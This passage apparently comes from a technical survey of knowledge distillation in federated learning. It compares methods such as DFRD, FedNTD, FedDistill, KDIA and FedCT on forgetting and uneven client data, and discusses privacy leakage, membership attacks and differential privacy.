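A generator can also change from round to round, because different clients take part and their models keep changing. *DFRD* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a generator that produces whole images on the server. It trains the generator to make images that the clients' combined prediction assigns to the intended class, that differ from one another, and that the student misclassifies but its teachers classify correctly.

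The last goal makes the images useful for teaching, but it also makes the generator's output change during training. Suppose it first produces tuberculosis images with dense shadows. Once the student has learned these, the generator meets this goal better by producing faint shadows, which the student still misclassifies. If the student then trains only on faint shadows, it may forget the dense ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

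DFRD counters it with a second, slower generator. After round t, the slow generator's parameters are

w_slow(t) = λ · w_slow(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · w(t)

where w(t) are the current generator's parameters. The student trains on images from both generators. In the main experiments λ was 0.5, so the slow generator's memory was short: parameters from five rounds earlier had a weight of under 2%.

The slow generator still produces older kinds of image, but the clients in the current round supply the targets for them. If the only client with tuberculosis examples is absent, the student may receive bad targets for images that it used to classify correctly. DFRD weights each client by its number of examples of the intended class. This reduces the influence of clients with few such examples, but it helps only if some participating client has that class.

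Removing the slow generator lowered accuracy from 25.6% to 19.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.0%, but results there varied by roughly ten points between runs. These accuracies are low partly because most clients could train only a small part of the network.

Luo and colleagues used full-sized networks to compare DFRD alone, where the student learned only from generated images, with DFRD added to FedAvg. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

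| α | DFRD alone | FedAvg | FedAvg with DFRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 20.6 | 32.9 | 40.8 |

The generated images improved a model that parameter averaging had already made fairly good, but they worked poorly as a replacement for averaging. On CIFAR-100, DFRD alone never scored above 3.2%. The results are the top scores from each run, so they can hide forgetting in later rounds.

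Lin and colleagues' generator caused no noticeable loss, probably because it was trained on real photographs before federated training began and then stayed fixed. The generators in FedGen and DFRD learn only from the clients' models, so they inherit those models' gaps and change with them. A pretrained generator avoids both problems, but one is more likely to exist for everyday photographs than for a rare disease.

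### What current studies use and report

Most of the studies in Freire and colleagues' review no longer rely on public data. Of the 51 studies, 43% use data from a generator or similar learned process, 27% use other synthetic data, such as altered or condensed examples, and 20% use public data. The rest combine sources or share a pool of unlabelled data. These percentages probably overstate the shift away from public data, because the review's search required each abstract to contain a term such as "synthetic data", "GAN" (a common type of generator), "data-free" or "proxy". The search missed Selective-FD, for example, which uses real unlabelled images.

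Few of the studies examine whether their reference data suit the clients. Only eight deal explicitly with reference data unlike the clients' data, and the others implicitly assume that the reference data cover everything the clients hold. Nearly all name some quality they want in the reference data, most often diversity, but only 26 report a number for any quality. The measures they use mostly come from research on image generation, where the aim is realistic pictures, so a generator could score well on them without producing any tumours. Although 43 studies claim that better reference data improve the final model, only 14 support this with an experiment or a correlation.

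Freire and colleagues propose a measure designed for federated learning:

D = (1/K) Σ_k MMD²(reference data, client k's data)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average features of two datasets. D is the squared MMD between the reference data and the hospitals' pooled data, with each hospital weighted equally, plus a fixed amount that depends only on how much the hospitals differ. A lower D is meant to indicate better coverage. D can therefore rank several reference collections for the same hospitals, but a high value may just mean that the hospitals are very different from one another. A rare disease may also have little effect on D, so the hospitals would still need to check each disease separately.

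None of the 51 studies has released all of its synthetic reference data, and only two have released part of it, as trained generators. Researchers who rerun a method therefore usually have to generate new reference data. If their accuracy differs from the original result, they can't easily tell whether the method or the data caused the difference.

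## How students learn from a global model or from one another

Clients can avoid searching for suitable reference data by distilling on their own private images. The server sends every client the same global model as the teacher, and each client trains its own model as the student. The students can still turn out very different, because each one receives the teacher's predictions only for its own client's images.

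### One teacher and two clients

Suppose a global model has learned five classes from the clients' mixed data. Client 1 has only cats and dogs, client 2 has only ships and trucks, and foxes appear only at other clients. The table gives invented probabilities from the global model, which acts as the teacher.

| Image | Held by | Cat | Dog | Fox | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | client 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
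| A dog | client 1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| A ship | client 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.895 | 0.10 |
| A truck | client 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.90 |

Each client minimises

CE(y, s) + λ · KL(t ‖ s)

where y is the true label, and s and t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. This is the usual distillation loss at a temperature of 1, except that λ, the weight on the distance from the teacher, can be any number from 0 upwards.

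The label "cat" contains no information about foxes, ships or trucks, so client 1's student learns about them only from the small probabilities in the teacher's predictions. The probability for foxes averages 0.085 on client 1's images but 0.001 on client 2's, so client 1's student is much more likely to keep recognising foxes.

If the student is flexible enough to fit every image, the loss is lowest when the student assigns class c a probability of (1 + λ · t_c) / (1 + λ) if c is the true class, and λ · t_c / (1 + λ) otherwise.

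| λ | "Cat" for the cat image | "Fox" for the cat image | "Fox" for the ship image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.035 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.056 | 0.0008 |

A larger λ preserves more of the teacher's knowledge but gives the client's own labels less influence, which is a disadvantage if client 1's cats are an unusual breed that the teacher often mistakes for foxes. The best λ therefore depends on whether the client will have to classify only its own classes or all five. No value of λ makes the two students equal, because client 2's probability for foxes never rises above the teacher's 0.001.

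In most methods, the student also starts each round as a copy of the teacher. The distance therefore starts at zero and grows only as local training changes the student's predictions, so the second term can slow the loss of old knowledge but can't add anything new.

### How local training erases absent classes

The catastrophic forgetting that DFRD tries to prevent on the server can also occur when clients train locally. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) tested FedAvg for it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. With IID data, the global model was about equally accurate on all classes in every round. At α = 0.1, its accuracy on a class it had recognised well often dropped sharply in the next round.

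They then traced the drop to local training by testing each client's model on two mixes of classes. The first matched the client's own data, and the second gave each class c a share of (1 − p_c) / (C − 1), where p_c is the class's share of the client's data and C is the number of classes. If a client has half cats and half dogs, and there are ten classes, the second mix is 5.6% cats, 5.6% dogs and 11.1% each of the other eight classes. Local training raised accuracy on the first mix and lowered it substantially on the second. Averaging the clients' parameters did not restore the lost accuracy.

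Song, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *FedDistill*, explain the loss by looking at a network's last layer. The score for class c is w_c · E(x), where E(x) is the feature vector of image x and w_c is a list of weights. With step size η and current probabilities q, one training step on the true label changes the weights by

+η · (1 − q_y) · E(x) for the true class y

−η · q_c · E(x) for every other class c

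At client 1, every image pushes the fox weights away from the features of cats and dogs. Real foxes share many of those features, so their fox scores fall too. Distillation changes the update to the fox weights to η · (λ · t_fox − (1 + λ) · q_fox) · E(x). This becomes positive once q_fox, the student's fox probability, has fallen low enough, which stops the decline.

### FedNTD and FedDistill

Lee and colleagues' method, FedNTD, applies distillation only to the classes that are wrong for the image, which they call "not-true" classes. It removes the true class from both models' predictions and rescales the rest to sum to one. For the cat image, the teacher's probabilities become 0.60 for a dog, 0.35 for a fox, and 0.025 each for a ship and a truck. The loss is

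CE(y, s) + β · KL(t̃ ‖ s̃)

where t̃ and s̃ are the rescaled probabilities and β plays the role of λ. Ordinary distillation contains the same comparison but multiplies it by the teacher's total probability for the not-true classes, which is only 0.20 here. FedNTD also removes the conflict between the label, which calls for a cat probability of 1, and the teacher's 0.80.

When a client has images of only one class, such as cats, the second term never involves the cat score, so it doesn't directly prevent the model from predicting "cat" for every image.

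Lee and colleagues prove that preserving knowledge of absent classes also makes the clients' gradients more alike, which should reduce client drift. In their calculation, each client weights class c by p_c + β(1 − p_c) / (C − 1). With ten classes and β = 4, the client with half cats and half dogs gives cats a weight of 0.72 and each absent class 0.44, instead of 0.5 and 0. The calculation treats distillation as if it supplied real examples of the absent classes, but the client has only the teacher's predictions for cats and dogs.

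Song and colleagues' method, FedDistill, groups classes by how common they are in the client's data. With ten classes, a class is scarce if it makes up no more than 10% of that data. The method then splits the student's distance from the teacher into three separately weighted parts, for the true class, the common classes and the scarce classes. Two further terms keep the student's features usable by the teacher's last layer, and the student's last layer usable with the teacher's features.

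An experiment on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 tested distilling the scarce classes, the true class and the common classes separately. Accuracy was 67.7% with none of them, 70.0% with only the scarce classes, 67.3% with only the true class and 66.8% with only the common classes. This supports the idea that the teacher is most useful where the client has little data. But these are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much accuracy on the scarce classes improved.

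Both papers measure forgetting as the drop from each class's highest accuracy in any earlier round to its final accuracy, averaged over the classes. A class that peaked at 80% and ended at 30% has a forgetting score of 0.5. The table gives Song and colleagues' results with 100 clients, with accuracy in per cent and forgetting in brackets.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedNTD | FedDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
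| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 35.4 (0.64) | 47.1 (0.46) | 47.8 (0.46) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 49.7 (0.43) | 54.9 (0.30) | 56.7 (0.27) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 55.6 (0.33) | 57.0 (0.25) | 58.9 (0.20) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 32.2 (0.35) | 35.3 (0.15) | 36.6 (0.15) |

FedNTD improved on FedAvg in every row, and the gain was largest where the data were most uneven. FedDistill's further lead is small, and Song and colleagues searched over several of its weights but used a single setting for FedNTD. The forgetting score can also mislead because it is measured from each class's best round. Accuracy that merely fluctuates raises the score, and a class that the model never learned adds nothing to it. On CIFAR-100, FedProx had a lower forgetting score than FedAvg (0.20) but was also less accurate, at 29.5%.

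A later comparison was much less favourable to FedNTD. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a dissertation supervised by one of FedNTD's inventors, compared FedNTD with FedAvg in 16 settings. FedNTD was less accurate in 13 of them, usually by 0.2 to 4 points, and in one of those 13 its results varied widely between runs.

Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Kim's runs lasted 320 rounds instead of 100 and gradually reduced the learning rate, which may itself limit forgetting. In these runs, FedAvg reached 68.7% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, almost twice its accuracy in Song and colleagues' test, which left less room for improvement. The weight given to the teacher also matters. When Kim tuned this weight separately, adding FedNTD's term to FedAvg on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy by 0.5 points with ten classes per client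 and by 0.9 points at α = 0.1.

### KDIA and the clients that miss a round

If only ten of 100 clients train in a round, the average of their models may already have lost knowledge of classes in the other 90 clients' data, so a student can't learn those classes from it. *Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning through Knowledge Distillation with Inequitable Aggregation* (Ma, 2025) addresses this with a method called KDIA. The server keeps the latest parameters from every client and builds the teacher from all of them. The student still starts from the average of the models trained in the latest round.

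Each client's weight in the teacher depends on how recently it took part, how often it has done so, and how much data it has. The server calculates the client's share on each of these measures, multiplies the three shares and takes the cube root. The recency share falls by a factor of e with each missed round. After the cube root, a client that last trained three rounds ago gets e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a current client that has the same amount of data and has taken part equally often. If ten of 100 otherwise equal clients trained in each round, the current ten would have just over a third of the total weight on average.

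Clients also train on synthetic features from a generator similar to FedGen's. The table gives percentage accuracy with 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. CINIC-10 is another image dataset with ten classes.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | KDIA's student | KDIA's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 50.4 | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 24.9 |
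| CINIC-10 | 0.1 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

The teacher was more accurate than the student in every row, and Ma recommends using whichever model does better. Much of the improvement may come from averaging over more clients. When Ma left out the generator and tested on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, distillation added little to the student, which scored 64.6% compared with 64.4% for FedAvg. The teacher scored 65.4%.

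The advantage also depended on how many clients took part. At α = 0.5, KDIA's teacher scored 2.4 points higher than FedAvg when 10% of clients trained per round, but slightly lower when 20% did. A λ of 0.5 worked best in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, and a temperature of 2 worked best at all three levels of skew. Like SCAFFOLD, KDIA relies on stored information about each client, so it is better suited to hospitals than to phones.

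### Why students differ from their teacher

A student that preserves the teacher's knowledge also preserves its mistakes, which are likely to be most common for classes with few examples anywhere. Suppose client 3 has one correctly labelled fox, for which the teacher gives "fox" a probability of 0.10 and "dog" 0.80. By the formula above, the best student at λ = 1 gives "fox" 0.55 and "dog" 0.40. At λ = 4 it gives "fox" 0.28 and "dog" 0.64, so it repeats the teacher's mistake even though it trained on the right label. FedDistill's extra weight on scarce classes works best when other clients have plenty of examples, and could make this problem worse if a class is scarce at every client.

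A student may also be too small, or built too differently, to copy a good teacher. In *FedCD*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with client networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 at α = 1. FedDF's accuracy was 94.4% when all clients used the same network and 84.9% to 86.2% in four mixtures of widths. But the narrower networks were also the teachers in this test, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed to the students alone.

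*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. How closely the predictions match is called fidelity. Students can fail to match their teachers even on the images they trained on, so the paper investigates whether training fails to find the matching parameters.

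High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If a teacher and a student are each right on 80% of images but make mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 60%. Lower fidelity can be useful, because a perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes. The 2021 paper discusses cases where a student with the same design as its teacher generalises better than the teacher despite failing to match it. When the researchers enlarged a CIFAR-100 training set with generated images, fidelity rose but test accuracy fell.

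In federated learning, two clients could distil from the same teacher and reach the same overall accuracy, yet still make different predictions for many images. Their predictions are likely to differ even more if the clients have different classes, because each student learns to match the teacher on different images.

### Matching scores or matching features

The losses above compare class scores or probabilities. A student can instead match the teacher's features, as in FedE2E. Different features can produce the same scores, so features can contain information that the scores leave out. Matching features might therefore help preserve knowledge of absent classes, but it also leaves the student less freedom to adapt. The two models' feature vectors must also have the same length, unless another component converts them.

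Kim's method, FedDr+, uses features to repair a fault in a different kind of local training. The last layer is fixed, with one direction v_c for each class c, and the client minimises

β · ½ · (cos(f, v_y) − 1)² + (1 − β) · ‖f − f_teacher‖² / d

where f and f_teacher are the student's and teacher's features for an image and d is their length. The first part, called dot-regression, turns the features towards the true class's direction. On CIFAR-100, with at most ten classes per client, dot-regression alone fitted the client's own classes better than cross-entropy but the absent classes worse, and the global model was less accurate. Adding the second part reduced how much the features moved for both groups of classes, even though the client had images from only one group.

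Kim also added different kinds of distillation to several methods. FedBABU is a version of FedAvg with a fixed last layer. The table gives the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

| Method | Data split | No distillation | All class probabilities | FedNTD's term | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | ten classes per client | 37.2 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| FedAvg | α = 0.1 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 43.8 |
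| FedBABU | ten classes per client | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| FedBABU | α = 0.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Dot-regression | ten classes per client | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| Dot-regression | α = 0.1 | 42.7 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

For FedAvg and FedBABU, the best kind of distillation depended on the data split. Feature distillation and FedNTD's loss term both helped FedBABU with one split and hurt it with the other. Dot-regression improved with every kind of distillation, probably because it forgets so much without any. Kim tuned the balance between the two losses for each combination, so differences of less than a point may not mean much.

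Kim then fine-tuned the FedDr+ global model on each client's data with the same loss and tested it on that client's own classes. With ten classes per client, accuracy averaged 83.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best model trained alone. Distillation from a global model can therefore be useful even to a client that only needs to recognise its own classes. These scores don't show how well the fine-tuned models still recognised the other 90 classes.

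Li and colleagues (AAAI 2026) studied distilling clients' models into the global model on the server. They found it "often unpredictable" whether scores or features would work better. With identical networks, scores alone beat features alone by 0.9 to 2.2 points on both CIFAR datasets. With networks of different widths, FedFD, a feature-based method, beat FedDF by 1.2 to 3.8 points in all four mixtures.

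Using both scores and features doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At α = 0.1, adding direct feature matching to score matching lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.5% to 85.0%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 60.1% to 62.2%. FedCD, which merges features from several layers and then compares summaries of their distributions, reached 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and 64.8% on CIFAR-100. However, each experiment ran only twice, and some results varied by more than a point. Groups of clients would still have to compare the options on data like their own.

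### Clients that teach one another

Without a server, a client may only be able to learn from the clients it can reach. Suppose the three hospitals are again in a chain with B in the middle, and only C's model has learned to recognise tumours. For one X-ray, C's model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.9, while A's and B's give it 0.1. Each time a hospital learns from another, its probability moves halfway to its teacher's. If B learns from C and then A learns from B, B ends at 0.5 and A at 0.3. If A learns from B first, B still ends at 0.5 but A stays at 0.1. A's result therefore depends on which hospitals it learns from and on which hospitals they have already learned from.

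Wu and colleagues describe two designs in which clients learn from one another. Def-KT uses mutual transfer, which is meant to prevent client drift. The other design is for networks where messages pass through several devices, and each device distils from its neighbours using a public dataset.

Alballa and Canini (2024), in *Practical Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Pre-Trained Models*, tested how much the choice of partner matters. They trained ten networks separately on CIFAR-10, then had each learn from every other, for a total of 90 teacher-student pairs. They repeated this for five ways of dividing the data and tested every student on all ten classes. By default, the student distilled on its own training images.

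Ordinary distillation, with equal weight on the labels and the teacher, could lower a student's accuracy, especially when the teacher was less accurate than the student. When the weight and temperature were tuned separately for each student-teacher pair, students with a much stronger teacher did best under most kinds of skew with more than half the weight on the teacher and a high temperature. Students with a weaker teacher needed less weight on the teacher and a lower temperature. When each client had 91% of its images from one class, low values of both generally worked best. Using one setting for every pair would therefore leave some students less accurate than they could be.

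The best teacher for a given student depended on more than accuracy, because a less accurate model may have learned exactly the classes that the student lacked. Tuning increased what students learned with every kind of split, but under two kinds of label skew it also increased what they forgot, so gains on some classes came with losses on others.

The researchers tried two other ways of limiting the damage:

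- In mutual learning, both models train at the same time, each on the true labels and the other's predictions. With labelled data, this did better than ordinary distillation when the teacher was weak, and students forgot little but also learned less. With unlabelled public images, it often lowered accuracy.
- In data-partitioning distillation, the student learns from the teacher on some images and from a frozen copy of its earlier self on the others. Without labels, it follows whichever model is more confident. This did badly when each client had mostly one class, probably because a model trained that way can be confident and wrong.

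Alballa and Canini also combined all ten models into one student, starting from either the least or the most accurate of them. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent when the teachers are weighted by their accuracy on each class. The public data were 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images.

| How the data were divided | Student's own data, worst start | Student's own data, best start | Public data, worst start | Public data, best start |
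|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.3 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Different amounts | 29.8 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 77.9 |
| 91% from one class | 43.7 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Random sets of classes | 19.2 | 75.7 | 65.4 | 73.3 |
| Dirichlet split | 28.6 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 |

When each client received a random set of classes, the same ten models produced a student with 19.2% or 75.7% accuracy, depending on which client's model and data came first. Using public images closed most of the gap, which suggests that the weak student's own data were the main problem. Those data may have been too few or too narrow to transfer what the teachers had learned.

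Starting from the best model therefore makes sense, but the clients need a way to identify it. Alballa and Canini used a labelled test set with all ten classes, which separate organisations may not have. Testing on each client's own data could favour a model that is accurate on only one class.

### Language models

In language models, too, copying the teacher closely is different from performing well. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students' and teachers' answers on mathematical reasoning and instruction following, measuring fidelity by word overlap and similarity of meaning. Distillation brought students' answers closer to the teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between fidelity and performance was weak and not statistically significant. Across several distillation methods and datasets, students also tended to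 do worse when the gap between teacher and student was too large, as in earlier work on images.

These experiments were not federated, but they suggest that a server shouldn't evaluate a client's language model by how closely its answers match the teacher's. A model whose answers differ most may have learned something useful from the client's own documents, or it may have lost knowledge contained in the teacher. The server would need to test the model on the task itself to tell which.

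Ye and colleagues describe a federated design that gives each client its own large teacher model and a small student model. The two learn from each other's soft labels and are also trained to match each other's internal features and attention. Clients send only the students' updates to the server, which averages them into a global student. On MIND, a dataset of news-reading behaviour, a four-layer student reached an AUC of 71.0%, compared with 69.7% for a compressed version of the language model BERT fine-tuned with FedAvg.

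When clients don't share one teacher, their students may receive conflicting guidance before the server averages them. Ye and colleagues warn that differences between clients' data may reduce the method's performance. The 1.3-point gain is in a single overall score, so some clients might have done better with ordinary fine-tuning.

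## What shared models and predictions reveal, and what protection costs

Uneven data would do less harm if clients could share some of it. Zhao and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which every client also trains on labelled examples of all classes. They divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients, with one class each, and gave the server another 4,000, split equally among the classes. The server trained a starting model on these 4,000 images, then sent each client the model and a random half of the images. FedAvg then reached about 73% accuracy, compared with 44% without the shared images.

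Zhao and colleagues describe the 2,000 shared images as 5% of the clients' data, but the images make up a third of each client's training set and lower its label skew, D_k, from 1.8 to 1.2. The starting model alone scored about 60%, so more than half of the gain came from labelled data the server already had.

The three hospitals would need 1,000 labelled X-rays, divided equally among the diseases, that the server was allowed to share. Zhao and colleagues consider such data harmless because it doesn't come from the clients. But the X-rays would still come from patients, and there may be no such collection for a rare disease. Clients therefore usually exchange parameters, predictions or generated examples, but all of these depend on private data and can reveal something about it.

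### What each kind of message exposes

Sharing parameters reveals the most, because the recipient can run the model on any input and examine its internals. FedDF's clients also send parameters, so its distillation step gives them no extra protection from the server. Clients that send only predictions reveal their models' outputs on particular inputs, and hard labels reveal less about each output than soft labels do.

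Shao and colleagues compared how much parameters, soft labels and hard labels reveal by trying to reconstruct private MNIST digits from each. The reconstructions were best from FedAvg's parameters, worse from Selective-FD's soft labels and worst from its hard labels. They had to use one attack for parameters and another for predictions, so part of the gap between parameters and soft labels may come from the attacks. They also tested only simple images.

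Using generated data can still expose information about clients, even though no real record leaves them. The generators in FedGen and DFRD learn from the clients' models, so the server still receives the parameters, and FedGen's clients also report how many examples of each class they have. Freire and colleagues warn that generated examples can themselves reveal which records a client trained on, and that most of the methods they reviewed do nothing to prevent this.

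### Inferring a client's mix of classes

A model tends to give extra probability to classes that were common in its training data, even when the input belongs to another class. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which cats and trucks were over-represented. The network gave pictures of horses an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

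A server can use this tendency without breaking the rules of the exchange. It chooses an equal number of reference images from each class and averages a client's probabilities over all of them. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could work for Hospital B.

| Reference images | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
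| Tumour | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

The server would estimate that about 63% of B's images show tuberculosis. That proportion is not sensitive for a chest clinic, but the mix of classes in a phone's data could reveal its owner's interests or health.

### Inferring whether a client used a record

A membership attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in a client's training data. If the record is a patient's X-ray and the client is a tuberculosis clinic, the answer may reveal a diagnosis. The attacker must already have the record. Shi and colleagues' attack works as follows:

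1. The server adds the record to the reference data and receives the client's probability p for its true class.
2. It obtains the same probability from models that probably did not train on the record. These can be the models of other clients with a similar mix of classes, or students that the server distils from the target client's predictions on other images.
3. It converts each probability to the score log(p / (1 − p)) and checks whether the client's score is unusually high.

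Suppose the comparison models have an average score of 1.4 (a probability of 80%) and a standard deviation of 1. If the client's model gives the record a probability of 99%, the score is 4.6. This is 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which suggests that the model has memorised the record.

Shi and colleagues tested both attacks on three schemes that share predictions, each with ten clients. The table gives results for DS-FL. The membership attack used distilled students, and the server set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the records a client had not used.

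| α | Largest error in a class's share, CIFAR-10 | Same error for a random guess | Training records found, CIFAR-10 | Training records found, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 13 points | 35.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 11 points | 20 points | 29.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 57 points | 12.9% | 1.4% |

The server's estimates of the class mix were much better than random guesses at every level of skew. The membership attack was strong on CIFAR-10 but hardly better than chance on Fashion-MNIST. The attack depends on models behaving differently on their training records than on new ones, and the CIFAR-10 networks probably overfitted, since each client trained from scratch on about 4,000 images.

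Skewed data made it harder to identify which records a model was trained on, because a model trained mostly on cats is confident about nearly every cat picture, including new ones. But these results are averages over all of a client's records, so they don't show whether the few records from its uncommon classes are easier to identify.

How often a flag is correct also depends on what share of the tested records are members. At α = 0.1, a server that tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags 129 members and 10 non-members, so 93% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 tested records are members, it flags 13 members and 99 non-members, so 12% of its flags are correct.

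Clients could refuse to predict on reference images that they had also trained on. Shi and colleagues got around this by distilling a copy of the client's model from its other predictions, or by requesting predictions on slightly altered versions of those images. These attacks found 4.5% and 4.2% of the training records on CIFAR-10 at α = 10, compared with about 20% to 22% for the direct attack using other clients' models.

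More local training increased the leakage. When DS-FL's clients made six passes over their data per round instead of two, the share of records found at α = 1 rose from 8.1% to 15.4%. FedDF works best with long local training, so the settings that help distillation may also expose more about individual records.

### The case for hard labels

The membership attack needs a probability to compute its score. If a client's model assigns a record's class a probability of 99% and the comparison models assign it 80%, they all give the same hard label, which doesn't reveal whether the client trained on that record. A hard label can still reveal this if only a model trained on the record would classify it correctly, which is most likely for unusual records.

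*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called FedCT that builds on this idea. Each client sends hard labels for a set of unlabelled public examples, and the server takes a majority vote. The clients add the examples with their winning labels to their training data and repeat the process. Because clients share only labels, they can also use decision trees and other models whose parameters a server couldn't average.

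The table compares FedCT with FedAvg and with distributed distillation, an earlier method that shares soft labels. Each entry gives accuracy in per cent, then the ROC-AUC of a membership attack, where 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. Five clients held IID data.

| Dataset | FedAvg (parameters) | Distributed distillation (soft labels) | FedCT (hard labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 / 0.73 | 70 / 0.61 | 77 / 0.52 |
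| Fashion-MNIST | 83 / 0.72 | 82 / 0.60 | 84 / 0.51 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 74 / 0.76 | 78 / 0.63 | 78 / 0.51 |
| Brain scans (tumours) | 66 / 0.73 | 68 / 0.60 | 64 / 0.52 |
| SVHN | 91 / 0.71 | 73 / 0.59 | 91 / 0.53 |

Hard labels made the attack almost useless and reduced accuracy only on the brain scans. Abourayya and colleagues caution that their measure can be a poor estimate of the real risk, particularly for the most vulnerable records. A few patients could be easy to identify even when the average is close to 0.5.

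The accuracy loss can be much larger when clients hold different classes, as it was for FedMD with one digit per client. Abourayya and colleagues tested ten clients with an extreme Dirichlet split (α = 0.01). FedCT scored 62.5%, compared with 73.5% for FedAvg and 55.8% for soft labels. Replacing the simple majority with a 90% quorum raised FedCT to 73.6%. A label that nine of the ten clients must agree on is unlikely to come from one client's special knowledge, so the quorum probably helped by removing bad labels.

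### Differential privacy and a noisy vote

Resistance to known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to better ones. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, by adding random noise to what a client or server releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the release. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

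P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak limit. The definition can also apply to a whole client instead of a single record, in which case D and D′ differ in all the data that one client contributed.

Suppose 100 hospitals vote on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour. A trusted server adds noise to each disease's count and announces only the disease with the highest noisy count. If one hospital switches its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, a total change of 2. Laplace noise with scale 2/ε is enough to hide the switch. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 votes.

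| Votes for the leading disease | Votes for the others | Chance that it still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 and 0 | almost 100% |
| 9 | 0 and 0 (91 hospitals abstain) | at least 96% |
| 1 | 0 and 0 (99 hospitals abstain) | 46% |

The noise is very unlikely to overturn a lead of 80 votes. If only one hospital recognises the disease and the other 99 abstain, its vote wins 46% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from noise alone. Without a filter that lets them abstain, the other 99 would vote for diseases they know and outvote it. The filter prevents this, but the noise removes most of the benefit.

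This calculation covers one image. With 5,000 reference images, the simplest accounting rule adds up the values of ε, so ε = 1 per image comes to 5,000 in total. A more economical approach uses Gaussian noise and allows a small probability δ that the limit fails. The required standard deviation is

σ = Δ · √(2 · log(1.25 / δ)) / ε

where Δ is the greatest distance that one client can move the whole list of counts. By changing its vote on every image, a hospital changes 10,000 counts by 1 each, so Δ = √10,000 = 100. For a total ε of 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 484 votes, nearly five times the number of hospitals. Even a unanimous vote would then often lose. The hospitals would have to label far fewer images, accept a larger ε or protect single records instead of whole hospitals.

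### Why noise can fall hardest on rare knowledge

The single vote illustrates a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a tumour image is labelled "tumour" with probability p if Hospital C joins the federation and q if it does not. Differential privacy for whole clients requires p ≤ e^ε · q. If the other hospitals almost never recognise tumours and q is 1%, then p can be at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. The guarantee therefore restricts the change in results that makes Hospital C useful to the others.

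Protecting single records reduces accuracy less here. Hospital C has nearly 1,000 tumour images, and a model trained on all but one of them would probably recognise tumours about as well. The federation can therefore learn what tumours look like while hiding whether it used any one image. For a disease with only one or two recorded patients, learning what the disease looks like again conflicts with hiding their records. If a patient has several X-rays, the guarantee also has to cover them together. Record-level protection suits hospitals better than phones, because a hospital's records belong to different people, while nearly all the data on a phone may belong to one person.

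A direct test of this prediction would compare accuracy on rare classes with and without noise. The experiments below report overall accuracy instead, so they can't show which classes lost the most accuracy.

### What noise cost in experiments

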